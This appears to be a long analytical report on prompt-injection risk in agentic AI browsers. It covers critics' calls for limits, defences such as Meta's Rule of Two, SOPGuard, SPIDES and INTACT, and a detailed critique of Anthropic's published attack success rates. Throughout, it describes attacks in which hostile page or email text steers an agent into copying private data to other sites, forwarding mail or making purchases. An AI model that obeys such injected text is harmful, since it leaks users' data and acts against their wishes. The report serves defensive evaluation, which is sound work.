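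David Kohlbrenner and Franziska Roesner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, think it is too early to release agentic browsers. In a statement covered in July 2026 by Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*, Kohlbrenner said that browser agents "aren't ready for the public" but "may get there in time". His warning was about browsers that hold the user's credentials, so it doesn't rule out an agent that reads public pages while logged out. The pair's study of seven products, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), found that four gave attackers ways around that policy. Their evidence is therefore mainly about what agents can access, and a lower attack success rate wouldn't fully address the problem they found. Roesner calls agentic browsers "a big step back" and compares the present with the 1990s, when just visiting a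 bad website could be dangerous. Thirty years of work have since made it safe to visit almost any site.

The NCSC's warning is also conditional. David C wants developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to rely more on fixed safeguards than on detecting hostile text. If a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it "may not be a good use case" for a language model. Each operator is left to judge how much risk is tolerable. It is unclear whether the NCSC has revised the post since.

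Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, said in a December 2025 report that chief information security officers "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to Alger (2025), in *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?*. The report's title, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, is milder, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* describes the block as lasting until companies can adequately manage the risks. Besides prompt injection, Gartner worried about mistaken purchases, credentials lost to phishing sites and employees who have the browser complete their security training. Several of these risks would remain even if browsers resisted prompt injection better.

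Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called a blanket ban futile because the tools had already spread through companies. Gartner doesn't appear to have revised its browser advice in 2026. In May, however, according to ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail*, it told companies to match their controls to each agent's autonomy and blamed failures on treating agents as "either locked down or fully trusted". This advice was about agents in general and didn't withdraw the browser ban, but the two are hard to reconcile unless browsers are a special case.

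By late 2026, most of these critics want limits or better evidence rather than a permanent ban. Anyone who insists on complete protection can dismiss even a perfect test result, because the next attack may be a kind the testers never tried. That standard would also rule out many email assistants and coding agents, which read untrusted text and can take consequential actions. Better results could satisfy critics who say "not yet", but apart from Willison, who early on demanded complete protection, none of them has named an attack success rate that would be low enough.

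## The case for hard limits on what the agent can reach

Supporters of hard limits concede the critics' main point, that some page will eventually hijack the model. They argue that the attack success rate matters much less if fixed rules keep the worst outcome small enough.

### A judgement or a rule

Most of the layers that vendors describe, including probes, action classifiers and the agent's own training, are probabilistic, because they depend on a model's judgement, which is sometimes wrong. A deterministic safeguard applies a fixed rule to facts that the attacker's wording can't change, such as which site a piece of text came from. If the rule keeps text from the user's bank out of every other site, the wording of an injection makes no difference. The rule can still fail if someone recorded the facts wrongly or drew the rule too narrowly.

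Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, argues for hard limits after a year of running a browser agent on signed-in sites. He considers even a 1% vulnerability rate unacceptable for an agent with access to banking, email and corporate systems. He wants safety limits written in code, and agents built for particular jobs instead of general browsing. He founded the company behind that agent, so he isn't neutral, but critics of release make the same objection to a 1% rate.

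Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the position into a rule of thumb for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

Meta's rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" and adds the ability to change things. An agent that reads a user's mailbox and sends replies has all three properties. Meta suggests removing any one of them. The agent could read only mail from trusted senders, work without real private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised by a person or some other reliable means. Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably.

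For browsing, Meta gives the example of a research assistant that may visit any site and fill in forms, but only in a browser with no stored logins. Logged-out browsing and blocking whole categories of sites, such as banks, are the simplest hard limits. Both are easy to enforce, but they rule out many of the tasks people want an agentic browser to do. More ambitious proposals aim to keep the agent logged in and restrict what it can do with what it reads.

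### How an agent carries data past the same-origin policy

Browsers already enforce a deterministic rule between websites, called the same-origin policy. When a script on one page tries to read data from another, the browser refuses unless the two pages have the same origin, meaning that the scheme (http or https), host name and port number in their addresses all match. Two pages in different folders of one site share an origin, but the http and https versions of the same page don't.

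The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users. If someone copies a delivery address from a shop's site and pastes it into a message to a friend, the browser doesn't interfere, because the person chose to do it. An agent can move data in the same way without the user choosing it, and there is no script for the browser to block. What the agent reads on one site stays in its interaction history, the record of instructions, pages and actions that the model receives at each step. An injection on another site can therefore obtain data that the policy would stop a script from reading, by telling the agent to write down what it read earlier.

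Wang, Chen and colleagues at Duke, Stanford and Berkeley measured how often this happens in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, using SOPBench, a benchmark they published in June 2026. Most of its pages are synthetic and modelled on real services. It covers ten kinds of private source, such as banking, email and pharmacy accounts, and five places where data could leak, such as a GitHub issue or a Google Form. In each attack run, the agent first did an ordinary task that involved private information. The user then gave it a harmless task on a second page, which contained injected instructions to write that information there. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

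The researchers tested five agentic browsers. They ran the three open-source ones 100 times for each pairing of source and destination, but ran Comet and Atlas only three times per pairing because they had to operate those by hand. With hand-written attacks, the published counts for Atlas add up to 99 violations in 150 runs, and Comet's rate was between 60% and 70%, depending on the model behind it. BrowserOS, a recent open-source browser, leaked personnel data to Reddit in only 3% of runs with GPT-5.4, but it leaked most kinds of data to Google Forms every time. Attacks refined by an automated search generally succeeded more often than the hand-written ones.

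These rates are far above the ones vendors publish, but the set-up favoured the attacker. The agent already had the private data in its history, and the hostile text was exactly where the user's task would take the agent. The study also didn't include Claude in Chrome or Google's agent, and OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas. The results are good evidence that the browser's own policy doesn't stop a hijacked agent from carrying data across sites, but much weaker evidence about how often someone will hijack a current product.

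Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS without any attack. When it visited two clean pages one after the other, no private data crossed between them. They then embedded the private page in a frame on the other page and asked the agent to summarise everything visible and put the summary in a text box. Private data crossed to the outer page every time. The case is rather contrived, since few people would ask for a public summary of a page that displays their inbox. But the leak needed no attacker, so a detector that looks for hostile instructions would have nothing to find.

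### SOPGuard, a check on what the agent types

The same team built a safeguard called SOPGuard, which applies the comparison of origins to the agent itself. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with that page's origin. If the agent derives something from the text, such as the average of some figures in a bank statement, the result inherits the labels of its sources. Before the agent types into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels on the text with the page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses and shows the user where the data came from and where it is going. The user can approve or deny the transfer, and approval makes it a deliberate copy of the kind the same-origin policy has always allowed.

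SOPGuard reduced violations on the benchmark to zero, with and without attacks. The researchers also tested it on four sets of tasks with three models and found no statistically significant change in how much the agent got done. On Mind2Web, one of the four sets, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 scored 32.8% without the guard and 32.4% with it. Runs took between 2.07% and 5.79% longer with the guard.

SOPGuard's weak point is how new text inherits labels. It uses the agent's own model to identify which earlier texts a new one draws on, because giving every new sentence the label of every site the agent had visited would be safe but would raise constant false alarms. The two stronger models did this almost as well as human annotators, even with data from ten origins, and the weakest model did noticeably worse. An attacker can target this step with text meant to make the model attribute stolen data to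 the current page. In Wang and colleagues' tests, attacks refined by automated search raised the violation rate slightly and needed many more attempts. SOPGuard is not fully deterministic, because its fixed rule can depend on information from a model that has processed the attacker's text.

It still compares well with trying to detect the attack. The researchers ran five published injection detectors on the benchmark's poisoned pages and on clean pages from the real web. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the poisoned pages but wrongly flagged 6% to 44% of the clean ones, depending on the type of site. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the poisoned pages. No detector did well on both counts, though the test did not include the vendors' own current probes.

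### SPIDES, step by step through one purchase

A rule that restricts moving data between origins can be both too strict and too loose. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. One test task required the agent to check a discount by carrying a product's name from a deals site to a shopping search engine. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, although the transfer was harmless. In one attack, a direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard did not intervene because the data never left the site, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs.

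In October 2026, researchers at ISTA, Microsoft and CISPA published a system that uses information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and who may receive it, and enforces fixed rules on where it may go. They illustrate it with a shop page that contains a pair of earbuds, a customer review with a prompt injection, and the user's saved card. Suppose the user asks the agent to buy the earbuds if the latest review is favourable.

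1. **Labels.** The user has put the shop on a list of sites whose operators they trust, and the shop has marked up its own page. The product name and price are trusted and public. The review is untrusted, because a customer wrote it. The card details are trusted, but only the user and the shop may read them.
2. **Masking.** Before the model receives the page, the software replaces the review and the card details with placeholders. The model can tell that there is a review, but the injection can't influence it yet.
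3. **Unmasking.** This task depends on the review. The agent can pass it to a second model that has no tools, but the answer comes back as another placeholder. To act on the answer, the agent has to unmask it, and the software then marks everything the agent does afterwards as possibly influenced by untrusted text. Later steps can't remove the mark.
4. **The rule at the point of action.** The agent tries to click "buy". The user may have an account at any trusted site, so the software assumes that a click there could use the user's authority. It allows such a click only if nothing untrusted could have influenced it. The review could have, so the software asks the user first.
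5. **The attack.** Suppose instead that the injection succeeds and the agent tries to type the card details into the attacker's site. The attacker is not among the card's permitted readers and untrusted text may have influenced the action, so the software stops this too unless the user approves it.

If the user had simply asked for the earbuds, the agent could have left the review masked and bought them without interrupting anyone.

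The design guarantees that, without the user's approval, untrusted text cannot cause an action in the user's account or send private data to an unauthorised reader. This holds even if the attacker chooses everything the model outputs, and the researchers tested it by replacing the model's choice of actions with the attacker's whenever hostile instructions reached the model. On a closed set of 28 websites, none of the 56 attacks succeeded with any of five models, while between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard. The zero comes more from the design than from the measurement, because the test supplied correct labels and a perfect user. The comparison also puts SOPGuard at a disadvantage, since 26 of the 56 attacks stayed within one site and half aimed at unauthorised actions instead of theft.

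The guarantee doesn't cover several kinds of harm. If untrusted text hasn't influenced the agent, SPIDES lets it send private data anywhere, so a mistake by the model can still leak something. A masked review can also mislead the user through the agent's final summary. And the permitted readers are whole websites, so the rules don't distinguish a user's sister from a stranger on the same social network.

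The larger difficulty is that SPIDES relies on websites to label their own content. On a trusted site, anything without a label counts as trusted and public. If a shop forgets to mark its reviews as untrusted, the agent will treat them all as trusted, including any that attackers post. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers. But screen readers still mostly work when that information is incomplete, whereas a single missing label can expose the agent to attack.

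### Doing without the websites' help

Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, doubts that websites could label their pages even if they wanted to, because outside scripts add and change content while a page loads. His system, INTACT (October 2026), identifies the source of each element by recording which script created or modified it. He compared it with the browser's standard attribution on 1,270 real pages and found that the browser credited the site itself with 58.7% of third-party elements.

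INTACT also gives the model one page element at a time and lets it propose an action only on that element. A hostile note that contains no link or button therefore can't cause a click. A conventional agent receives the whole page at once, so a note in one corner can lead it to click a button in another. Before the agent acts on anything from a third party, the software prompts the user.

Iqbal tested this on 1,091 real pages with added injections, using a model instructed to obey them. An ordinary planner followed the attack on 73.1% of the pages. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks reached the plan, where they could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. In most of these cases, the attacker's own form field or button drew attention and, out of context, looked like a normal next step.

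The main drawback of isolation is slower planning. The median time to plan a task rose from 2.5 to 83 seconds, though Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would bring it down to 12.5. By his measure, isolation disrupted 3.7% of the tasks. He used a model to assess this from the elements each plan selected, and nobody carried out the plans, so the real share could be larger.

INTACT trusts whatever the site delivers, including reviews that a shop stores and displays. Because the model sees each element separately, a hostile review still can't direct a click elsewhere on the page. But if the review includes its own link, the consent rule for third parties wouldn't cover that link. The tests also didn't include attacks that span several pages, such as the cross-site theft in SOPBench.

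### What the limits cost

The most obvious objection is that a restricted agent is less useful, which is true for the crude limits. Meta also admits that its rule fits some popular uses badly, such as agents that run in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

For the finer limits, the loss depends on the model. The task results that Zverev and colleagues published work out as follows:

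| Model | Tasks finished with no defence | Tasks finished with SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Opus 5.5 gained because masking hid login details in documents that had led Anthropic's safety filters to block some tasks. For Sonnet 5 and the other vendor's models, scores fell by 5 to 11 percentage points with SPIDES. It also roughly doubled the estimated cost of running a task, to between $0.37 and $1.42. A company might well accept both for an agent that handles its mail. But the test covered only 56 tasks on model websites with complete labels, and the loss on the real web is unknown.

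The more serious drawback is the extra prompts, because all three systems refer doubtful cases to the user. SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and SOPGuard required 0.22. INTACT would have interrupted the user on 112 of 1,091 ordinary tasks if it asked only about third-party elements, and about half of those interruptions concerned cookie and consent dialogs. Zverev and colleagues assumed that users always distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones, but the professional testers in Anthropic's coding study were far less reliable. If people approve nearly everything, a deterministic rule that asks for their approval does little to stop an attack.

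Supporters can reply that these prompts are rarer and easier to answer. A message such as "this text comes from your bank and is going to Reddit" gives the user a specific transfer to judge, and most people would presumably say no. This is plausible, but the published tests of these systems didn't measure how real users respond. A vendor could instead block the action without asking, which would make the limit a hard one but would also stop legitimate transfers, such as sending a friend an order number.

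An agent can also do harm without leaving a site it needs. A rule about origins doesn't help when a hostile email tells the agent to forward other emails, because everything happens inside the mailbox. SPIDES can catch this if the mail service labels incoming messages as untrusted. An action classifier may let the agent send a contract to a false supplier, but SPIDES would pause because the address came from an untrusted message. The user would then see a request to send the contract to the supplier, just as they had asked, and many would approve it.

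### What products enforce by default

Google's design for Chrome comes closest among the mainstream products. For each task, the planning model proposes sites, and what Google calls a trustworthy gating function decides which are relevant. Google divides these into sites the agent can only read and sites where it can also act, and calls the two lists Agent Origin Sets. If a page contains a frame from a site on neither list, the model doesn't receive the frame's content. The agent can pass data only to sites on the second list, according to a company statement quoted in Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (2025). CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* adds that Chrome checks web addresses the model generates against a list of permitted ones.

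Under these limits, a hostile page that the agent reads while comparing hotels couldn't send the agent to the user's bank, because the bank has nothing to do with the task. This limits the damage with little inconvenience to the user. It is looser than information-flow control, though, because it depends on a judgement about which sites are relevant. If a task legitimately needs both the user's mailbox and an outside form, both belong on the list of sites where the agent may act, and the rule no longer keeps the mail out of the form. Iqbal points out that the limits also don't screen out text that a third party's script writes into the main page, because that text carries the site's own origin and Chrome's agent reads it as the site's content.

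It is unclear how much of this design Chrome enforces by default in late 2026. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the preconditions for cross-site theft in Chrome with Gemini, among other products, though the theft would still require a successful injection.

Anthropic and OpenAI have simpler fixed limits, such as blocked site categories and, in Atlas, a ban on downloading files. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate customers, accepts the principle behind stricter limits. It warns that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and tells security teams to keep the agent's tasks within permitted bounds.

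None of the main vendors appears to track data from page to page and enforce fixed rules on where it may go, at least by default. SOPGuard runs in a modified version of BrowserOS, and SPIDES and INTACT are research systems with public code. SPIDES would need websites to start publishing labels. SOPGuard and INTACT don't need websites' cooperation, so a vendor willing to accept the extra prompts, and in INTACT's case the delay, could start adapting either today.

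## What the published attack rates measure

Without such limits, the case for releasing today's products depends heavily on how rarely attacks succeed. With safeguards on, Anthropic measured attack success rates for its browser agent of 11.2% in August 2025, 1.4% in November and 0% in July 2026. These rates can't be compared directly because Anthropic used a different test each time. When it later ran November's model and safeguards on the newest test, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time instead of 1.4%.

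### A year of figures

Anthropic published its first attack success rates in August 2025, when it announced the pilot. In 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, all run in autonomous mode, new safeguards cut the rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. Anthropic didn't name the model or say how many times it ran each case. No whole number of successes out of 123 gives 11.2%, so it presumably ran some cases more than once or averaged the results in some other way. It is also unclear whether any safeguards were on when it measured the 23.6%. Anthropic's text describes that figure as browser use without its safety mitigations, but the chart caption mentions "only previous safety mitigations", which suggests that some were already on.

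The same post also reports results on a separate "challenge" set, which Anthropic built from four types of browser-specific attack, such as form fields hidden in a page's code and instructions placed in a tab's title. The new safeguards reduced the success rate on this set from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic didn't give the size of the set. If 35.7% is a simple proportion, the test could have had as few as 14 tries. An attack that works one time in ten would fail all 14 times in about 23% of such tests.

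In November 2025 Anthropic switched to an automated attacker it calls "Best-of-N", which tries and combines injection techniques already known to work. It got 100 attempts in each test environment. With no safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5. The safeguards from the August pilot reduced that only to 7.6%, and the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Three other models ended up between 1.9% and 2.4%. Each rate is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% means about 30 to 45 successes. Anthropic did not say how many environments these came from, so they could all have come from one badly defended environment or from 30 different ones.

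By May 2026 the newest models had almost stopped failing this kind of test, so Anthropic hired professional red-teamers to look for new attacks in more complex web environments. It chose 129 environments from the results. In each one, software inserts hostile text into a page that the model later reads or sees in a screenshot, and a program checks whether the harmful action took place. Anthropic makes 10 attempts per environment, or 1,290 in all. It used the same set in its system cards for Sonnet 5 in June and Opus 5 in July, and apparently again in the August post on general availability.

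The table gives the main results. All the 2026 rows are for models that reason in writing before they act, a setting Anthropic calls thinking.

| Date | Model | Test set | Attacker | Tries | Tries counted | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | Not named | 123 cases, 29 scenarios | Anthropic's testers | Not stated | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Aug 2025 | Not named | Four browser-specific attack types | Anthropic's testers | Not stated | Not stated | 35.7% | 0% |
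| Nov 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Earlier automated test | Best-of-N program | 100 per environment | Attacks the model encountered | 8.0% | 7.6% (August's), 1.4% (improved) |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 environments | Professional red-teamers | 10 per environment | Attacks the model viewed | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| June and July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Same 129 | Same | 10 per environment | All, in environments chosen so that the model views the attack | 31.5% | 0.08% |
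| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Same 129 | Same | 10 per environment | As above | 3.7% | 0% |
| Aug 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Red-teamers' set | Professional red-teamers | Not stated | Attacks that reached the model | 17.6% | 16.7% (November 2025 probes) |
| Aug 2026 | Opus 5 | Red-teamers' set | Professional red-teamers | Not stated | Attacks that reached the model | 3.8% | 0% |
| Aug 2026 | Fable 5 | Red-teamers' set | Professional red-teamers | Not stated | Attacks that reached the model | – | 0.3% |

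### What changed between the tests

The biggest change was in who wrote the attacks. The November 2025 test used a program that recombined known tricks, while the 2026 set used new attacks invented by people. Anthropic wrote in the November post that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks, so the 1.4% came from what the company itself considered the weaker kind of attacker.

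A safeguard's performance also depends on the attacks it faces. The pilot's safeguards more than halved the attack success rate in August 2025. In November, against the automated attacker, they reduced it by less than a quarter for Sonnet 4, from 13.8% to 10.7%, and hardly at all for Opus 4.5.

Thinking also affects attack rates, though not always in the same direction. Anthropic ran the November 2025 tests without thinking and switched it on for the August 2026 comparison because Fable 5 can't run without it. On the 129 environments with no safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time with thinking and 17.8% without. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time with thinking and 4.3% without.

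Anthropic also changed how it judges whether an attack succeeded. In November 2025, another AI model made that decision. That model is no longer available, and Anthropic says its replacement, combined with manual review of apparent successes, produces fewer false positives. Some attacks counted as successful in November may therefore not have been, and the new grading alone should lower the measured rates.

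The denominators differ in smaller ways. Anthropic usually leaves out attacks that never reached the model. In June and July it said the 129 environments were selected so that the model always sees the attack, but in August it noted that fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than reached the other models. Opus 4.5's rate would therefore be lower if it counted every attempted attack.

Even on the same test, newer models have not always done better. Without safeguards, 5.9% of attacks in the 129 environments succeeded against Mythos Preview, and 29.7% succeeded against its successor, Mythos 5. Sonnet improved, with the rate falling from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 0.93% for Sonnet 5. Opus 4.5, from 2025, did better than both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, assuming that the August post used the same set of environments. A customer who upgraded to a newer Claude model over this period could have ended up with one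 that was easier to hijack, though in most of these cases the safeguards compensated for this.

Part of the unevenness probably comes from how the red-teamers worked. According to the May system card, they developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried the same attacks on other models. The August post describes the attacks only as coming from professional red-teamers and doesn't mention Opus 4.7. A transferred attack can fail on a new model because nobody tuned it to that model. Opus 4.7, for example, resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests but worse in the browser test, where attacks succeeded against it 40.0% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged in May that the set might miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8 or other models. The same caution applies to Opus 5, which came out two months later. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 lists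 the browser results under a heading about adaptive attackers, and the introduction says that the attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios, but the red-teamers optimised the browser attacks against an older model.

Anthropic says it never trains on the 129 environments, but it does train on its library of successful attacks. It has not said whether that library contains other work by the same red-teamers. If it does, later models and probes may have been trained on attacks closely resembling the test attacks.

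One comparison avoids most of these problems. In May, with the safeguards of that date, attacks on Sonnet 4.6 with thinking succeeded 23.6% of the time. The Anthropic card for Sonnet 5, published on 30 June, reports 1.16% for the same model in the same environments with newer safeguards, about a twentyfold improvement. The rate without safeguards is 50.7% in both cards, so neither the model nor the attacks appear to have changed. This is the best evidence in the series that Anthropic's safeguards got better and that the falling rates aren't just a product of changing tests. However, it covers only one set of attacks, which Anthropic already had when it introduced the new safeguards.

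### The same model and safeguards on two tests

In its August 2026 post, Anthropic reported testing Opus 4.5 against the newer attacks with the strongest safeguards it had in November 2025. The attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time, compared with 17.6% without safeguards. The safeguards therefore stopped about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, down from more than four-fifths on the old test.

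Most of the increase from 1.4% to 16.7% probably comes from the attacks themselves. Thinking was off for the older figure and on for the newer one, but in Anthropic's published results for browser use without safeguards, thinking has never doubled a model's attack rate, and this increase is twelvefold. Better grading should have lowered the newer figure. The more complex web environments may account for some of the increase.

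Critics of release can use this to support their case. Anthropic cited the progress behind the 1.4% when it opened the extension to every Max subscriber, and someone reading the post at the time would have thought that roughly one attack in 70 got through. The same model and safeguards let through one in six of the kind of attack that professionals were writing six months later. The difference came from the choice of attacks, which a margin of error doesn't cover. With well over 2,000 attempts, the ordinary margin of error on the 1.4% was about half a percentage point if the attempts were independent.

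The 16.7% rate is probably higher than the chance that an arbitrary hostile page would have hijacked the extension in 2025, because Anthropic chose the 129 environments for the quality of their attacks. An average attempt by the same red-teamers would presumably have succeeded less often, and most criminals are not professional red-teamers. By the time these attacks existed, Anthropic was also replacing the safeguards they beat. Still, a skilled person could have written attacks like these in November 2025, and users couldn't tell from the published rate how much better such a person might do than Anthropic's program.

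Anthropic has since retired the older test, because no attack in it succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or the action classifier. That is sensible, since a test that every new model passes can't show which one is better. As a result, the current 0% and the earlier 1.4% can be compared only through Opus 4.5. The fair comparison is on the newer test, between 16.7% for Opus 4.5 with its own best safeguards and 0% for Opus 5 with today's. That is a larger improvement than the one from 1.4% to 0%, but it also starts from a much higher attack rate than anyone outside Anthropic knew about.

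### Small mismatches between the documents

Opus 5's rate without safeguards is 3.70% in the July card and 3.8% in the August post. One success in 1,290 tries equals 0.08 percentage points, so the two figures differ by one or two successes. The August run used medium effort with a thinking setting that lets the model adjust how much it reasons, and it counted only attacks that reached the model. Either the settings or the counting rule could explain the difference.

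Opus 4.8 with safeguards has two published attack rates, 0.5% and 0.08%, and both are correct because Anthropic updated the safeguards between the two measurements. The May card reports 0.5% with the earlier safeguards, when attacks succeeded in 5 of the 129 environments. The June and July cards report 0.08% with the updated safeguards, which represents a single successful attack.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's June 2026 card for the two. Fable 5, the version on general release, has extra classifiers that block some requests or pass them to another model. Anthropic tested only Mythos 5 for agentic safety, reasoning that Fable 5 would inherit its behaviour and have additional protection. With automatic approval on, however, the attack success rate was 0% for Mythos 5 and 0.3% for Fable 5, or about four successful attacks if the rate counts every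 attempt. Anthropic has not explained why the more protected version did worse.

Chance could explain the difference. If the two versions had the same true rate and four attacks succeeded between them, all four would be against Fable 5 about one time in 16, or more often if successes tend to cluster. So there is little evidence that Fable 5 is weaker than Mythos 5, and a difference between 0% and 0.3% on this test is a weak reason to choose one model over another.

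### What zero successes in 1,290 tries rules out

An attack can have a success rate above zero and still never succeed in a test. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in 1,290 tries is (1 − *p*)¹²⁹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.23%. The result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than about one success in 430 tries. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of tries, gives the same answer.

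The tries were not independent. Opus 5's 3.7% attack success rate without safeguards corresponds to about 48 successes. If these had been spread at random, roughly 40 of the 129 environments would have had at least one, but only 11 did. Some environments were easy to break and most never broke, so ten tries in one environment provide much less evidence than one try in each of ten environments.

It is safer to treat each environment as a single observation. None of the 129 environments was broken, so, with the same confidence, an attacker with ten tries would get through at least once in no more than about 2.3% of comparable scenarios, or one in 43. Anthropic's other clean results don't lower this limit much, because all the tests used the same 129 environments. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each scored zero with and without thinking, and Mythos 5 scored zero with thinking, for a total of 6,450 tries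 without a success.

A model can also score zero on one run of this test and fail on the next. In May, with safeguards on and thinking off, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.8. In June, one succeeded, although the newer safeguards did much better overall. The change is too small to mean that the safeguards got worse.

Neither bound covers kinds of attack that the red-teamers didn't write. The calculation treats the 129 environments as a random sample from a larger population of attacks, but Anthropic picked them by hand. The old zeros don't show how often a new technique would succeed, just as thousands of attempts in November 2025 didn't show how often the attacks of 2026 would.

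The zero result also holds only with automatic approval on, when both the probes and the action classifier are running, as The Decoder noted. Anthropic ran the models in the software for Cowork, which always uses the probes, even when automatic approval is off. But the July card compares the bare model only with the full set of safeguards and gives no rate for the probes alone. It therefore has no rate for users who skip all approvals, and so have no action classifier, or for users who approve each action by hand, whose protection depends partly on their own attention.

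An attack success rate measures how often attacks succeed once the agent encounters them. A user's risk also depends on how often the agent encounters attacks, which none of Anthropic's posts about the extension estimates. A 0.2% success rate could mean almost no harm if hostile pages are rare, or many victims if attackers plant attacks on popular sites.

### What the other vendors publish

This scrutiny is possible only because Anthropic publishes so much. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's documents for Opus 4.8 with those of three competitors. Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of use, including browsers, and for some showed how attackers' success rate rises with repeated attempts. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. Meta, which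 releases models that others can run themselves, offered a set of 97 agent tasks but no browser test.

| Vendor and models compared | Uses with a published injection test | Shows effect of repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors | No |
| Google, Gemini 3 series | None | No |
| Meta, Llama | Agent tasks | No |

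OpenAI and Google both run automated attacks against their own agents, so they evidently have figures they could publish. They may keep them private because a bare percentage is easy to misread, and a company that reports a rate of 31.5% without safeguards can look worse than one that reports nothing. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether Chrome's agent resists injections better or worse than Claude does.

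VentureBeat's comparison doesn't include Perplexity or Microsoft. Wang and colleagues tested Perplexity's Comet in a set-up that favoured the attacker, so their attack rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's. The 2025 AI Agent Index found that few agents of any kind have their own published safety evaluations.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, again has separate sections on coding, computer use and browser use. In the summary, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark, which is separate from the browser test.

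### What a comparable figure would need

One vendor's products can be compared over time only if their tests partly overlap. Whenever Anthropic introduces a harder test, it could run the previous model and safeguards on it and publish the result at once. It published such a result for Opus 4.5, but nine months after the original figure. If it had done so in May, when it introduced the 129 environments, readers would have learned three months earlier how little the November safeguards helped in those environments.

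The attackers would also need to work on the product under test, with its safeguards on, and be free to change their approach when an attack fails. Testing Opus 5 with attacks developed against Opus 4.7 can show that it resists what worked on the older model, but not how it would do against people who had spent the same time attacking Opus 5 itself.

A useful report would give counts as well as percentages: how many environments were tested, how many attempts were made in each, how many attempts reached the model, and how many succeeded and in how many environments. It would specify the approval and thinking settings, and include the settings that customers use. Because a classifier that blocks everything would also score 0%, the report would also include how often the safeguards stopped or disrupted harmless work, which Anthropic's browser tables leave out.

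Comparing vendors is harder. The closest attempt so far is a one-week contest that Anthropic and the security firm Gray Swan ran for the May card. Red-teamers attacked models from several companies without knowing which was which, and 4 of the 12 scenarios involved browser use. But Claude ran without the safeguards it has in Anthropic's products, while the other models ran in their production configurations, which may have included safeguards. The next round, in June, replaced the browser scenarios with computer use.

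An independent tester could build on that design by running each company's browser agent as sold, with the same attackers spending the same time on each. The main obstacle would be the size of the test, because to support a claim that attackers can break fewer than one in 1,000 such scenarios, the tester would need about 3,000 different scenarios with no successful attacks.

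## Whether low rates hold against attackers who adapt

If testers write every attack in advance, even a test with 3,000 scenarios and no successful attacks can't show how well safeguards would hold up against a real attacker, who can study what failed and change it. The vendors' case holds only if a low attack success rate in a test predicts a low rate against someone who keeps trying. Critics doubt that it does, and they can point to Opus 4.5, whose rate with safeguards rose from 1.4% to 16.7% when Anthropic tried newer attacks. But the professionals who wrote those attacks apparently hadn't tuned them to Opus 4.5, so the result doesn't show how much further an adaptive attacker could push the rate.

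### Twelve defences, attacked one at a time

The critics' best-known evidence is a paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from the vendors OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

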